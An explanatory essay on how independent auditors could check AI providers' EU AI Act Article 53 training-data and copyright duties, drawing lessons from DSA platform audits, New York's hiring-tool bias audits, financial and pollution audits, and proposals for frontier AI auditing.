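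X's audits suggest that a company can replace an auditor that criticises it. FTI's 2024 report gave conclusions on duties under investigation, and Zornetta counts nine breaches in it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating, and KPMG found no negative conclusions on individual duties in BDO's report. Albert asks whether the audits already suffer from "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they check.

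However, of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. A critical auditor can also keep its client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification, so FTI's independence did not produce the change FTI wanted.

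Holznagel also criticizes the audit work itself. EY used the text of the law as its audit criteria, supplemented by Meta's own definitions, and agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the law requires Facebook to handle certain complaints without undue delay, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called such a definition inadequate. EY also described inspecting a single notice sent through Facebook's reporting form to check that the sender got a receipt. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should instead draw samples of a platform's content, chosen to suit each risk.

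The audits worked better on the platforms' transparency reports, which resemble the public summary under Article 53. Deloitte applied Zalando's method to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from those published. It also found errors in Booking.com's count of official orders to act against illegal products. It couldn't reach a conclusion on LinkedIn's report because LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems that produced the figures. A company could publish a plausible training summary with similar errors, and an auditor with the right records could find them.

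OpenAI, a general-purpose model provider, will soon face such an audit. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the resulting duties, which concern matters such as systemic risks, advertising and data access for researchers. They don't include documenting training data, so the audit won't check OpenAI's Article 53 documents.

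### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in US employment cases.

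For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, so an employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool leaves the real decision to people, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

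The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them. Three-quarters of the state's test calls to the city's hotline also did not reach the right department.

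The published ratios can also mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined data show 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women selected, a ratio of 1. An Article 53 auditor could make the same mistake by averaging opt-out compliance across all of a company's crawlers when one of them ignores opt-outs.

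According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules also left the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise concerns about the reliability of the data and the range of demographic groups covered. They work for an audit firm that sells compliance software, but their concerns are plausible, since an auditor who has only the employer's data can't easily tell what is missing from it.

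### When the client pays

Audits of company accounts are the oldest test of mandatory independent auditing. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Listed companies still pay for their own audits, but Congress then banned their auditors from selling them most other services and created a public body, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors.

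Those inspections continue to find weak work. Auditors had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The PCAOB deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and insufficient evidence doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The figures also can't be used to tell how much of the problem comes from client payment, because there is no comparison group of listed companies that don't pay their auditors.

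*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The researchers changed the system for a random half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

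The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the improvement. Pollution is also easier to check a second time than the origin of a training dataset. But the result makes it hard to believe that professional standards are enough when the client can choose a more lenient firm.

### Rules and proposals for AI

The Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators only in its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It may also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for them early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must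 then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions give the company some of the discretion that weakened the New York law. The company is the first to judge whether two models are similarly safe, and it may well find no evaluator to appoint if it offers unattractive terms. The evaluators also test the model's risks, so they have no reason to check its copyright policy or the domains in its public summary.

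*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a full audit, in which auditors with access to confidential information would check the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies. The proposal has four assurance levels. Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and some other contributors work for groups that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the idea.

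- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more access and covers the company's risks as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require methods that aren't ready yet. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

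These levels concern safety, but deliberately hiding a dataset would also be serious deception. If the proposal is right about what auditors can currently do, no auditor could guarantee that a training summary omits nothing.

Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by making them disclose financial ties to the company they audit, using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and requiring waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want an accreditation scheme, a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay them. An audit's conclusions would lapse once their main assumptions no longer held. This would suit Article 53, since further training can make an accurate summary out of date.

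Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring audits. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits will probably do little for rightsholders, because the law, like those in California and New York, is mainly about safety. But they could create a group of auditors with experience inside AI companies, which Article 53 audits would need.

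Researchers who test models without a contract need protection from the company, which can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. The Code contains a limited version. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk after release and may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

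A researcher who tries to make a chatbot recite song lyrics would probably not qualify, because copyright infringement isn't one of the systemic risks the chapter requires companies to assess. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow good practice. Extending that protection to tests of training data would take companies little engineering time, but the tests could produce evidence for people suing them, which may be why companies haven't offered it.

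### Choosing the auditor

The table compares three ways to appoint an auditor. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that notified bodies are organisations EU countries designate to check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the "skilled person" who reports to the regulator Ofcom under the UK's Online Safety Act.

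| | The provider chooses freely | The provider chooses an accredited auditor | The regulator assigns the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | DSA audits | Notified bodies | Skilled persons in the UK |
| Independence | Weak, because the company can replace a critical auditor | Better, if the accrediting body removes lenient firms | Strong towards the company, but the auditor depends on the regulator for work |
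| Competence | The company knows what skills its systems require but may prefer a familiar firm | The accrediting body can test skills beforehand | Depends on the regulator's judgement and on who is available |
| Access | Set by contract, unless the law guarantees it | The same, perhaps with standard terms | The regulator can back the auditor's requests with its own powers |
| Liability | The auditor may avoid conclusions that a regulator could contradict | The rules can protect auditors who follow the standard | The regulator can share what it knows and protect the auditor by law |
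| Cost | The company pays and can look for a cheap audit | The company pays, and accreditation adds to the price | The company can still pay through a fee, but the regulator needs staff to run the system |

For Article 53, the best arrangement would probably combine the last two. An accrediting body would test auditors' skills in data engineering and copyright licensing, and the AI Office would assign auditors to providers by lot. Auditors would receive fixed fees from a fund to which all providers contribute. The assignment would have to exclude firms with a conflict of interest, which could be difficult while there are few qualified auditors. Under Article 92, the Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but the article doesn't require a yearly audit of every provider.

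Until the law changes, any Article 53 audit will be voluntary, and a company has good reasons not to commission one. If the auditor finds pirated books in the training data, the report could become evidence in a copyright case. A company with clean records might still want an audit to reassure its customers. The first audits would therefore probably make the industry look better than it is, much like the published impact ratios in New York.

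### False assurance

Critics of such audits worry about "audit-washing", in which a favourable report lends a company credibility it hasn't earned. The risk is greatest when the criteria are vague. For example, the DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use personal profiles. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save users' choice of this feed, but EY didn't raise this as a problem in its audit. Holznagel thinks this is because EY never worked out what the duty required. Readers of the audit report could conclude that the feature complied.

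Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that more outside experts won't help if they judge a model by standards the provider set. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals of dangerous requests as successes, assuming the model could have complied. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but it is still a choice about which kind of error to prefer.

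Defenders of early audits reply that criteria develop through use. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as an active process of making things auditable. An auditor who asks for a data inventory every year gives the company a reason to keep one. Holznagel criticizes the first DSA audits but thinks auditors should interpret vague duties themselves, and he accepts that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. The audit reports also published the companies' own definitions for the first time, so outsiders can now dispute whether 72 hours is too long.

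The DSA's rules on protecting children support part of this reply. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on what platforms should do. In Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, KPMG staff suggested that platforms could use these as benchmarks for auditors to challenge, but they did not know how far this would happen. Scott and Jahangir found that by the 2026 round, most companies were comparing their measures with the guidelines. But the Commission wrote those guidelines, while many auditors had merely repeated the law. Negative conclusions also fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Companies may have improved, but auditors also withheld conclusions, and X replaced the firm that had criticised it most, so the fall isn't clear evidence of progress.

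Article 53 has an advantage here because many of its criteria are already precise. An auditor can tell without years of practice whether a company listed the top 10 per cent of its scraped domains. For the vaguer duties, auditors should publish the interpretation they used and state which claims they did not audit.

### What an auditor could certify now

New York's experience suggests starting with which models the rules cover. Outsiders often can't tell whether a missing training summary breaks the law. A provider that claims an exemption or a later deadline should therefore have to publish the claim and the reason for it, and an auditor should check the claim against the provider's records.

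Auditors should also give a separate conclusion for each claim, because readers would learn as little from an overall verdict as they do under the DSA. With full cooperation from the company, auditors could now give reasonable assurance on most of duty (a), the technical documentation, because they can confirm most of the entries using the company's logs and hashes. They couldn't give it on the entries about where the data came from, because they can't rule out a hidden source. For energy use, the assurance would cover only whether the company followed the method it describes.

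For duty (b), which requires companies to give information to downstream providers, an auditor could confirm that customers received every item in Annex XII and that the company answered their questions on time. The auditor could also test whether the documents give a "good understanding" of the model for a few named uses, but should limit the conclusion to those uses.

Duty (c), the copyright policy, is only partly ready for audit. An auditor can establish that a policy exists, that staff handle complaints, and that the company's own crawlers followed robots.txt during a stated period. An auditor can't give reasonable assurance on other opt-out signals until the Commission decides which ones count, or certify that all the copying was lawful while courts disagree about what the law allows.

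An auditor needs to draw two separate conclusions about the public summary under duty (d). The auditor could recalculate the list of domains and the dataset sizes from the company's inventory, much as Deloitte did with Zalando's figures, and give reasonable assurance that the summary matches the inventory. No auditor could yet give the same assurance that the inventory is complete. If the company has no inventory, the auditor should report that as a separate failing, because the summary then has no sound basis.
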